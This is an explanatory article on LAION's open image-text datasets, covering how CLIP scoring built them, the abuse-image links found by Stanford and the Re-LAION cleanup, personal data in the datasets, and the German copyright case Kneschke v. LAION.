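# LAION: its open image datasets, the abuse-image findings and the copyright case

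## What is LAION, and how did it build its image datasets?

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a nonprofit association in Hamburg, Germany, that publishes free datasets and models for AI research. Its best-known releases are LAION-400M (2021) and LAION-5B (2022), two very long lists of images on the web. Each entry, called an image-text pair, contains an image's web address and a short text describing the image. Developers need huge numbers of these pairs to train image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, took theirs from LAION. In April 2023 a German photographer sued LAION over copyright. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, and LAION later replaced the dataset with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION,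 2024).

### The founders and their budget

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generates images from text, but did not release the model or its training data. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a Hamburg school, was then spending time on a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. He worried that if one, two or three companies controlled the technology, it would have "really bad effects for society", he told Bloomberg in an April 2023 profile, which Gulf News reprinted as *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*. He and others on the server decided to build an open dataset. They opened their own server in March 2021, according to the newsletter article *LAION Roars*.

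Jenia Jitsev, a researcher at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, wanted a freely available DALL-E that scientists could study, and met Schuhmann online while looking for one. Accounts differ on who founded LAION. *LAION Roars* describes Schuhmann and two co-founders meeting on Discord, while *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a March 2023 Helmholtz interview, names both Jitsev and a Jülich colleague, Mehdi Cherti, as co-founders. Other early members lived in Paris, Bucharest and Cologne. The group became a German registered association, and LAION's *PRIVACY POLICY* gives its legal name as LAION e.V.

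The often-repeated cost of $10,000 comes from Schuhmann's remark in the Bloomberg profile that the group had "maybe a budget of $10,000 from donations". For LAION-400M, the donors were doodlebot.ai and Gentec Data. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) names two sponsors for the later dataset: Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and Stability AI, which went on to launch Stable Diffusion. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had offered in the Discord chat to pay for computing. *LAION Roars* reports that he donated between $9,000 and $10,000, but Schuhmann described the contribution to Bloomberg as access to cloud processors that would normally have cost that much. LAION also received further support, since the 2022 paper thanks both companies for "continuous financial support" without giving amounts. Stability later hired two of LAION's researchers.

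The $10,000 is at best the cash cost of gathering the data. It leaves out the volunteers' unpaid work, the computers they lent (some belonging to friends and relatives who didn't know what they were helping with), and time on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at Jülich. Some 300 small rented cloud machines collected the images for LAION-5B, while LAION's researchers used JUWELS Booster to test the quality of the data by training models on the finished lists. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German association, funded the supercomputer time. The biggest model they trained on LAION-400M used 400 graphics processors for 88 hours, or 35,200 processor-hours. Even at one dollar per processor-hour, that run would have cost more than three times the $10,000.

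### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of her dog on her website. In the page's code, she adds the alt text "black dog running on a beach", a description for visitors whose software reads pages aloud.

Some weeks later, Common Crawl visited the page. This American nonprofit has archived public web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free; a recent monthly snapshot covers around three billion pages. It also publishes smaller files that list each page's links and image tags. LAION's software read only these files, which was much faster than reading whole pages, and picked out every image with alt text. A program guessed the language of the text, and then the dog picture's address and description went into a queue of about 500 million others.

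One of the rented machines then downloaded the photograph. Each machine processed 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes. The software discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes, along with duplicates and suspiciously large files. Automatic filters also checked for illegal images but missed some.

What decided the photograph's fate was CLIP, a model that OpenAI had released in January 2021. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million image-text pairs to judge which text belongs to which picture. The version LAION used turns an image into a list of 512 numbers and a text into another list of 512, and the training pushes the two lists towards the same direction when image and text match. Cosine similarity measures how far they agree in direction. For an image list *a* and a text list *b*, it is

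cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

With three numbers instead of 512, the dog photograph might be (1, 2, 2) and its description (2, −1, 2). The top of the fraction is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 and both lengths are 3, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the same photograph had the useless alt text "free shipping today", with the list (6, 2, −3), the top would still be 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, but the second list would have length 7, so the score would be 4/21, or about 0.19. LAION would have kept the first pair and dropped the second.

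The group chose the cut-off by judgement, setting it at 0.3 for LAION-400M after looking at samples (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021, *LAION-400M*). Schuhmann acknowledged in the August 2021 announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, that 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed fine in many cases. For LAION-5B, in 2022, the group lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP.

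LAION-400M ended up with 413 million English pairs. For LAION-5B the group started from some 50 billion candidates, and the CLIP score removed about 90% of them. The 5.85 billion that remained fall into three subsets:

- 2.32 billion pairs with English text, called LAION-2B-en;
- 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, led by Russian (10.6% of this subset), French and German;
- 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine, often because the text was only the name of a product or a place.

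In a hand check of 3,456 filtered pairs from LAION-400M, Schuhmann counted only three bad captions, though the announcement does not define a bad caption. A more serious problem is that the filtering, the most important step in building the dataset, relied on CLIP, and nobody outside OpenAI could examine CLIP's training data. In the 2022 paper, Schuhmann and colleagues admit that they cannot assess the bias this introduces, and cite an earlier audit that found cases where CLIP scored a malicious caption above a harmless one. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same scoring still being used in DataComp, a later open dataset.

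### Links instead of pictures

If the dog photograph passed, LAION published its web address, alt text, width and height, similarity score, and an estimate of whether it was pornographic, but not the photograph itself. LAION-5B also included an estimate of whether the picture carried a watermark. LAION released the CLIP number lists and a search index so that people could search the collection by typing a query. A free licence covers LAION's own metadata, but the pictures remain under their owners' copyright.

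LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and states that the association discarded all the photos after scoring them. However, the 2021 announcement lists a 10-terabyte version of LAION-400M that includes the pictures, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and marks it "for internal use", so at least one set of copies remained after the scoring. The photographer's lawsuit concerned whether German law allowed even the temporary download.

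Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the pictures again. LAION wrote a free tool for this, img2dataset, which can download 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine with a fast connection. Downloading all of LAION-5B takes about a week on ten machines.

The images on LAION's fixed list of links can disappear when sites close or pages move. Schuhmann and colleagues say they can neither guarantee that the images will still exist nor offer an archive of them. An owner can also put a different picture at the same address, so that LAION's caption and score no longer match the image. Two laboratories that download "LAION-5B" a year apart will therefore train on different collections, which works against the dataset's aim of making research repeatable.

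The format gives the photographer only limited control. If she deletes her dog photo from her site, nobody who downloads the images later will get it, and LAION presents this as a form of automatic removal. But copies that others have already made remain, and LAION acknowledges that old versions of its lists circulate on file-sharing networks beyond its control.

### LAION-Aesthetics

Most images on the web are dull product shots and logos, and a generator trained on them learns to produce similar images. In August 2022, *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) presented subsets of LAION-5B that a small model had selected for visual appeal. The model uses CLIP's numerical representation of an image to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Of the English image-text pairs, 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5,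 and only 625,000 at least 6.5.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the aesthetic ratings used to train the predictor to three sources. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom cast 87.4% of the votes. The small remainder were logos rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann built the predictor alone and chose between versions by eye.

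Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, nearly all of them paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists. In a second collection, 208 of 214 street scenes by the French painter Edouard Cortès scored that high, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

Those headline results use a much stricter cut-off than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion. At 5, the effect is weaker but still present. Picasso's median score was 5.51, so at least half of his works would have passed. The median was 5.73 for the museum's European paintings, 4.56 for Islamic art and 4.65 for Egyptian art, so a cut-off of 5 would have kept most of the European paintings and dropped most of the other two groups. Some of that gap probably arises because flat pictures tend to score higher than photographed objects, as Taylor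 and colleagues suggest.

### Stable Diffusion and Imagen

For the first Stable Diffusion models, the developers' own documentation settles which data went in. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, lists four successive versions:

| Version | Continued from | LAION data | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1 | – | LAION-2B-en, then 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B | 237,000, then 194,000 |
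| v1-2 | v1-1 | English pairs with an aesthetic score above 5, a low watermark estimate and at least 512 × 512 pixels | 515,000 |
| v1-3 | v1-2 | Same as v1-2 | 195,000 |
| v1-4 | v1-2 | LAION-Aesthetics V2, score 5 and above | 225,000 |

Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained first on the full English list and later on the more attractive images, so Schuhmann's announcement that the team was training it on the "5+" subset is incomplete. LAION itself had given the developers the aesthetic subset. Yet the 2022 paper said that models should "under no circumstance" be put into production using the dataset as it stood. The model card similarly warns that LAION-5B contains adult material and is unfit for products without extra safeguards.

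Google trained Imagen partly on the older list, LAION-400M. The developers introduced Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reproduces their statement that they trained it on about 460 million pairs from inside Google and about 400 million from LAION. In the same statement, they cite an audit that had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, and give this as one reason for not releasing Imagen to the public at the time.

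It is hard to establish how much newer generators depend on LAION. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability's 2024 documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only "a wide variety of data", some synthetic and some publicly available.

### OpenCLIP

OpenAI had published CLIP but not its 400 million training pairs, so outsiders could use the model but not repeat the experiment. OpenCLIP, a free program for training similar models, supplied the code, and LAION supplied the data. In the 2022 paper, Schuhmann and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's originals. In these "zero-shot" tests, the model sorts pictures into categories without having trained on labelled examples of them. It chooses the category whose name has the list of numbers most similar to the picture's. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

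| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smaller model (ViT-B/32) | 63.3 | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, larger model (ViT-L/14) | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| ObjectNet, larger model | 69.0 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| Average of 35 tests, larger model | 55.7 | 51.8 | 54.6 |

The smaller copy of CLIP performs as well as OpenAI's original. The larger copy performs worse when trained on the same amount of data, but almost catches up when trained on over five times as many pairs. The gap is widest on ObjectNet, whose photographs people took in their own homes for the test, so neither training set is likely to contain them. The reproduction also relied on OpenAI's work, because LAION had used CLIP to select its pairs. Jitsev said in the Jülich interview that later tests without this filter also worked, with some loss of performance.

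*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports on OpenCLIP models trained on up to two billion LAION pairs. Their performance improved along a power law, meaning roughly that each tenfold increase in scale cut the error by the same proportion. But OpenAI's models and the LAION-trained ones improved at different rates on different tasks, despite identical designs and similar training recipes, and the researchers concluded that the difference came from the data. They could not have shown this with OpenAI's models alone. They released their models and evaluation code so that others could check the work.

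*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from June 2026, still names the LAION family of datasets as the most common source of open data for replicating CLIP. LAION has also released large audio and video datasets.

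## How did child abuse images get into LAION-5B, and did the cleaned version solve the problem?

LAION took its image-text pairs from a general archive of the web, and some ordinary websites in that archive hosted child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION's automatic filters missed some of it. The 2024 cleaning removed every link that matched lists of known abuse images. It could not detect altered or unreported images, and it did not change models that developers had already trained on the old data.

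### LAION's filters and the early warnings

In the announcement of LAION-400M, Schuhmann describes filters that, like the caption check, relied on CLIP. The software compared each image with a list of category words, some of them sexual, and tagged it "NSFW" (not safe for work), "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY". It then deleted images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" that also seemed to involve children. Other pornography stayed in the dataset with its tag. Schuhmann wrote that the group felt obliged to filter because it could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal content.

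Schuhmann's hand check of 3,456 pairs had already shown that the tagger missed eight of the 12 explicit images. He didn't consider this a problem because explicit images made up less than 1% of the sample. But at that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 1.4 million explicit images, and any image wrongly tagged "UNLIKELY" skipped the check for child-related words in its caption.

David Thiel, who later led the Stanford study, told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out every known abuse image during collection. LAION had instead written its own keywords, some of which an image model was unlikely to interpret correctly. Thiel also blamed the websites. Many platforms compare new uploads with lists of known abuse images, but this misses pictures uploaded before the checks began or before they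 were added to the lists, and a web crawl collects those too.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first outside audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), within weeks of LAION-400M's release. They typed harmless words for nationalities and family members into LAION's search page and got pornography, including scenes of rape. They also found that, of 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, in the caption, 34% had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's tagger had marked 79% of those as "UNLIKELY" to be NSFW. The search results are stronger evidence than this count, which is crude because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a plain text search also finds inside "photo".

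Birhane and colleagues also gave examples of CLIP scoring the worse caption higher. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, an accurate description scored 0.28, too low to pass, while one that called her a smiling housewife scored 0.31. They warned that web datasets of this size include images of sexual abuse, and that a model might memorise one and reproduce it. They thought that if such data were released at all, a research-only licence might be better. The next year LAION released a dataset 14 times as large. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy in Image Datasets* that a 2024 audit by Birhane and others found that hateful and toxic content became more prevalent as the LAION datasets grew.

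In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by the name Lapine uploaded a photo of herself to a site that searches LAION-5B and found two pictures of her face that her surgeon had taken for her medical file in 2013. She had authorised only his private use of them. He died in 2018, and she suspects that the photos left his practice after that. Ars Technica, in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), confirmed her account and found thousands of similar patient photos. When her friend asked how to remove the pictures, the LAION engineer Romain Beaumont advised asking the website that hosted them and added, "We are not hosting any of these images." LAION had a removal form, but it was for European citizens, and only for photos that came with the person's name.

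LAION's members knew that child sexual abuse material could get into its datasets. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on Discord that they had tried to remove such images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", as 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 a user told Hugging Face about a LAION-5B caption that seemed to describe abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway.

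### The Stanford study

The AI researcher Alex Champandard told Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, about another suspicious caption. Thiel began investigating in September 2023. The first examples he checked did not match any known abuse images, but he then searched the dataset more systematically.

US law did not allow Thiel's team to view CSAM, even to verify it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) therefore relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from files. He submitted web addresses from LAION's list to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its hash with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA produces similar hashes for images that look alike, so it can recognise resized copies. Thiel also compared exact file hashes and used software to flag possible abuse images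 that were not on any list of known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may legally view such material, checked the results where it could.

The study found 3,226 suspected items, about one in every 1.8 million entries. Outside experts validated 1,008 of them. Thiel called his count "a significant undercount" because the hash lists are incomplete, many pictures had vanished from the web, he had no access to LAION's original copies of the images, and the software that flags explicit pictures makes mistakes. He also couldn't check every entry, because PhotoDNA by default accepted about five addresses a second, and the full list would have taken 37 years at that rate.

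About 30% of the links Thiel tried were dead. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the real number could be two to five times what he had found. That would mean roughly 2,000 to 5,000 items if he meant the validated ones, or 6,500 to 16,000 if he meant all the suspected ones.

Thiel thought the illegal images probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion's ability to produce abuse imagery, especially when the same picture occurred repeatedly, because repetition reinforces the likeness of a particular victim. He did not argue that they were the main reason for this ability. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children can combine the two. Repeats are common in LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which describes a dataset built from the later cleaned version, cites an estimate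 of 700 million duplicate images.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said in a statement that day that EU data protection law required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately.

LAION has since complained that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg only one day before their release, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw normally tell the responsible organisation first, so that it can act before the news spreads. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the release, and said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". Gizmodo reported that LAION took the data offline after receiving an embargoed copy of the report, which is compatible with LAION's account if a journalist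 supplied the copy. Stanford had reported the image addresses to C3P and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), so that the images themselves could be removed.

LAION has a good point about timing, since it acted within a day of hearing the news and would probably have taken the links offline sooner if it had been called earlier. But the August 2022 complaint had taken seven months to get an answer, so a researcher who knew that might reasonably have doubted that a quiet warning would work.

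### How LAION cleaned the list

If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the corrected list with the old one to get a list of links to abuse images. Partly for this reason, Thiel had come to think that LAION's datasets should be "scratched". LAION instead removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so that the few illegal ones would be hard to identify.

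LAION could find those links without opening them because it had already computed a hash for each image to guard against data poisoning. In an early 2023 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned that an attacker could corrupt models by slipping false images into a dataset. When a dataset is a list of links, an attacker who controls a linked web address can swap the picture. The hashes let developers check whether a downloaded file was still the right one.

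A year later LAION used the same hashes to look for CSAM. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that also catalogues abuse images, supplied 16.2 million hashes between them. Thiel sent another 3,114. LAION's software compared these lists with its own and deleted the entries whose hashes matched.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
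| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Different links removed | | 2,236 |

The three match counts add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the sum as 2,236, probably because the lists overlap. C3P had validated many of Thiel's finds, so some links would be expected to appear on both lists. If C3P's list matches links A and B, and Thiel's matches B and C, there are four matches but only three links. Counting links more than once in this way would account for the 625 extra matches.

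LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024 in two versions. Re-LAION-5B research leaves out the matched links and other entries that automatic filters flagged as suspicious, in total 1.121% of the original, or about 65 million pairs. Re-LAION-5B research-safe also leaves out most of the pornography, for a total of 3.044%, or about 176 million pairs. To download either version, users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions for research use. These requirements partly match the restriction Birhane and colleagues had suggested three years earlier, although the licence itself is permissive.

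These removals don't explain the new total. LAION-5B had 5.85 billion pairs and Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion, a drop of more than 320 million. Depending on which version the new total describes, some 150 to 260 million pairs are unaccounted for. LAION gives no explicit reason, but it does say that Re-LAION contains only links that it has checked against the lists of known CSAM. It could not have checked an image without a hash, and it could not have computed a hash for an image that had already disappeared from the web by early 2023. So the missing pairs are probably dead links. (LAION also writes that it had hashes for "all the original LAION-5B images", which fits this explanation only if "all" means all those it could still download.)

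### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for links to potential CSAM known to its partners by July 2024, and says the number "clearly refutes" claims that the dataset contained many thousands. The bound is reasonable for images the hashes could recognise, because some matched links no longer lead anywhere, and LAION estimates that about 1,228 were already dead when Thiel did his study. But it doesn't refute the claims of many thousands, because it excludes any images the hashes couldn't recognise.

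LAION's matching used exact hashes. If someone crops an abuse image, shrinks it or saves it in another format, the file gets a different code and the match fails. An image that nobody has reported to C3P or the IWF has no code on their lists.

LAION's own figures suggest the gaps are large. The 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the IWF can account for at most 1,147 of the removed links (1,129 plus 18). At least 1,089, nearly half, must have matched only Thiel's far shorter list. Some of those may be images that Thiel suspected but nobody confirmed. Others may be altered copies of known images, which PhotoDNA can recognise but exact hashes cannot. Thiel's 3,226 suspected items already exceeded LAION's supposed maximum.

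This doesn't prove that thousands of illegal links remain in Re-LAION-5B. The additional filters removed tens of millions of entries and probably caught some abuse images that were on no list. But the figure of 2,236 covers only the links LAION could recognise, and nobody knows how many illegal links it failed to recognise.

### Old copies and trained models

The cleaned list does not affect pictures people had already downloaded from the old one. LAION has urged laboratories to switch to Re-LAION-5B or use it to clean their old copies, but it cannot make them do so.

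Trained models are harder to clean than datasets because a developer cannot look up one picture in a model and delete it. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI told Ars Technica in 2022 that further training could reduce the influence of particular images, but Lohanimit and colleagues cite evidence that models do not fully forget a concept they have learned. Retraining on clean data would avoid this problem, but copies of the old model would remain on other people's computers.

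Thiel was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on only lightly filtered data. He estimated that people had built thousands of other models on it, and wanted platforms to stop offering any that lacked safety measures. Stability AI replied that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that its own models used a filtered part of LAION-5B. Google told 404 Media that later versions of Imagen had not used LAION data.

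Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset and days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In the same story, Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

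Runway's decision came too late to have much effect on offenders. In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web abuse communities. Thorn blamed both the CSAM in the training data and the combination of adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. Hash matching addresses only the first cause. Of the two Re-LAION versions, only research-safe does much to address the second, by removing most of the pornography.

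### Children's photos and other personal data

While LAION was cleaning the dataset, Human Rights Watch reported that it also contained ordinary family photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, some with details that made the children easy to trace. LAION says the organisation sent it 399 links, 41 in a first report and 358 in a second. It removed all of them, though it found private information behind only some, and Human Rights Watch confirmed the removal.

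Human Rights Watch counted 720 children, while LAION counted links. One link can lead to a class photo of many children, so an average of 1.8 children per link is plausible. Human Rights Watch's count of Brazilian children and LAION's second batch of links are both 358, but neither organisation connects the two, and the match may be a coincidence.

Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. It does not describe them as a random sample, so the result cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset. The result does make it very likely that many more identifiable children remain, and hash lists of abuse images do not help find them.

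Later audits found other kinds of private material. Lohanimit and colleagues used software to search LAION-400M for pictures similar to known pregnancy ultrasounds, and identified 833 ultrasound images. Some displayed names, places, dates or phone numbers. Parents often post these scans for friends and family, and may not have expected them to end up in a dataset. The 833 images are a tiny share of the 400 million, but the researchers searched for only one type of medical image.

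LAION's cleaning also did not extend to other datasets made from the same web archive. The largest audit of this kind, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), examined DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs released in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B that overlaps substantially with it. The audit found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. CommonPool's makers had taken more precautions than LAION, including a tool that blurs faces when users download the images. The audit estimated that this tool misses at least 100 million real faces, and users can switch it off.

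Smaller datasets are not necessarily safer. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful pictures of minors in NudeNet, a collection of about 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. That is about one in a thousand, a far higher rate than Thiel found in LAION-5B, though NudeNet's makers had gathered some of the pictures from pornography sites. The collection had been available since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited or used it, or used software trained on it.

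Amazon has since scanned its training data in advance, as Thiel thought LAION should have done. In 2025 it reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items to NCMEC and removed them before training, Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). All the reports came from matches with hashes of known CSAM, according to Stanford CIS, a law research centre, but investigators do not confirm every such report. Amazon has not told child-safety officials where the material came from, which may make it harder for police to find the perpetrators and protect the victims.

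## Was LAION allowed to copy a photographer's picture?

Two Hamburg courts have ruled that LAION was allowed to copy the picture. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, heard the photographer's final appeal in September 2026, and the case was still pending on 6 December. The case concerns the copy LAION made of one photograph to check its caption, not the training of any model.

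### The photograph and the lawsuit

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, found in early 2023 that LAION-5B listed many of his pictures, and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links" to public images, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). LAION also billed him $979 for an unfounded complaint, Mezha.Media reported. He sued LAION on 27 April 2023, according to Hahn's *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION*.

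LAION's reply was correct about the published dataset, but Kneschke sued over the earlier download of one photograph. A stock agency showed a watermarked preview for free and sold licences for the clean version. LAION's software downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. Since at least January of that year, the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to access the site with "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked for an injunction to stop LAION from copying the photograph for such a dataset again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

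Under German law, even a temporary copy needs the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. Either of two exceptions for text and data mining, both based on a 2019 EU directive, could have permitted LAION's copying. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, unless the rightholder has reserved that right. For works on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for mining, and rightholders cannot opt out.

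| Question | Regional Court, 27 September 2024 | Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did LAION make a copy? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the caption check text and data mining? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the agency's notice machine-readable? | Probably | Not shown for 2021 |
| Does section 44b allow the copy? | Doubtful, left open | Yes |
| Does section 60d allow the copy? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the three-step test change the result? | No | No |

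### Was there a copy?

LAION admitted downloading the picture but argued that section 44a allowed it, as an exception for fleeting copies such as those a browser makes while displaying a page. The Regional Court rejected this argument in a judgment that the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) published in English with a commentary. LAION had not said how long it kept the files, and it had programmed their deletion itself. It had also fetched the picture specifically to analyse it, so the copy was not a side effect of some other process.

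The point about programming is weak, because somebody has to program every automatic deletion. But the court could hardly call the copy fleeting without knowing how long it had lasted. Kneschke and LAION still disagreed about whether LAION had deleted the file. Pesch notes that the court did not discuss how long section 60d would have let LAION keep it.

### Was the caption check text and data mining?

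Section 44b defines mining as the automated analysis of one or more digital works to obtain information, "in particular about patterns, trends and correlations". The Regional Court found that comparing a picture with its caption means looking for such a correlation. The Higher Regional Court agreed and added that the link between image and text is information in any case, according to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026).

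Kneschke relied on a narrower reading of data mining from German legal scholarship. On this view, mining uncovers information hidden in data, whereas AI developers want the creative content and use it to make competing pictures. The Regional Court could not see a clear difference between the two. It also said the argument treated three separate steps as one: building a dataset, training a model on it and generating new pictures.

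Pesch praises the court for separating the steps but thinks it gave up too easily on distinguishing free information from protected expression, a distinction copyright law depends on. Even with that distinction, Kneschke's argument is stronger against training than against LAION's caption check, which only measured how well a caption matched its picture.

He also argued that lawmakers were not thinking of generative AI in 2019. The Regional Court answered that Common Crawl had been collecting web pages since 2008, and that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under the mining exception. That duty would make little sense if the exception did not apply to building their datasets.

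Lawyers disagree about what the appeal ruling covers. Bird & Bird, in *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, reads it as extending the exception to training generative models. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the judges ruled only on the caption check. The narrower reading is more convincing because the Federal Court of Justice describes the ruling the same way in a press release reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

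### Could a machine read the agency's notice?

Both courts were willing to let Kneschke rely on the agency's notice, although he had not written it, it was older than section 44b, and it never mentioned text and data mining. They disagreed on whether the notice was machine-readable.

The Regional Court leaned towards accepting a reservation written in ordinary language, though this did not affect its decision. The AI Act requires developers to look for reservations with state-of-the-art technology, which the judges took to include AI that understands ordinary language. They thought it contradictory to let companies build ever better language models under the mining exception without making them use such models to read reservations. Kneschke had only pointed to tools available in 2023, but the judges suspected that LAION already had suitable technology in 2021, because its software could process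 captions.

The Higher Regional Court rejected that inference. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges reasoned that a program that compares captions with pictures can't necessarily evaluate long terms of use. They were right about CLIP, whose score doesn't show whether a clause forbids downloading.

The Higher Regional Court held that a machine must be able to interpret a reservation as well as detect it, and that Kneschke had to show that machines could do so at the time of the download. He argued that a programmer could easily have written a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The court also left open whether anyone who mines data might have to write such a tool. Because its answer applies to the technology of 2021, the same sentence on a website might count as machine-readable today.

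Pesch would require a fixed format even now, such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone, or the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for opting out of data mining. Pesch argues that the exception was meant to give miners legal certainty, and that no language model reliably finds and interprets every notice. Under the Regional Court's reasoning, even a photographed handwritten note could count as machine-readable.

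There is also a practical problem, because software has to copy a website's text to read the notice, and the notice may forbid that copy. The Regional Court thought the exception for fleeting copies could solve this. Pesch replies that German lawmakers wanted to spare miners from having to work out which copies are fleeting.

Fixed formats can fail too. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that a Dutch court held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI bots was not a valid reservation. A photographer who sells through an agency also does not control the agency's robots.txt file. Bird & Bird therefore suggest that photographers and agencies agree on the form of any reservation in their contracts.

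The Higher Regional Court has the better argument for a download in 2021, since nobody had shown that software of the time could interpret an opt-out written in plain language. Its standard is less helpful for later downloads because it changes with the technology, and photographers and developers can't tell from the ruling when a plain-language opt-out became, or will become, enough.

### Is LAION a research organisation?

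If section 60d applies, the notice is irrelevant. Kneschke objected that LAION's purpose under its statutes was to promote research, not to do it, and questioned whether the collection was scientific.

The Regional Court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, including preparatory work such as collecting data. The court considered it enough that LAION had published the dataset for free, which made it available to AI researchers. The Higher Regional Court went further and classed creating the dataset as applied research. Bird & Bird report that the judges pointed to LAION's new filtering methods, such as its use of CLIP.

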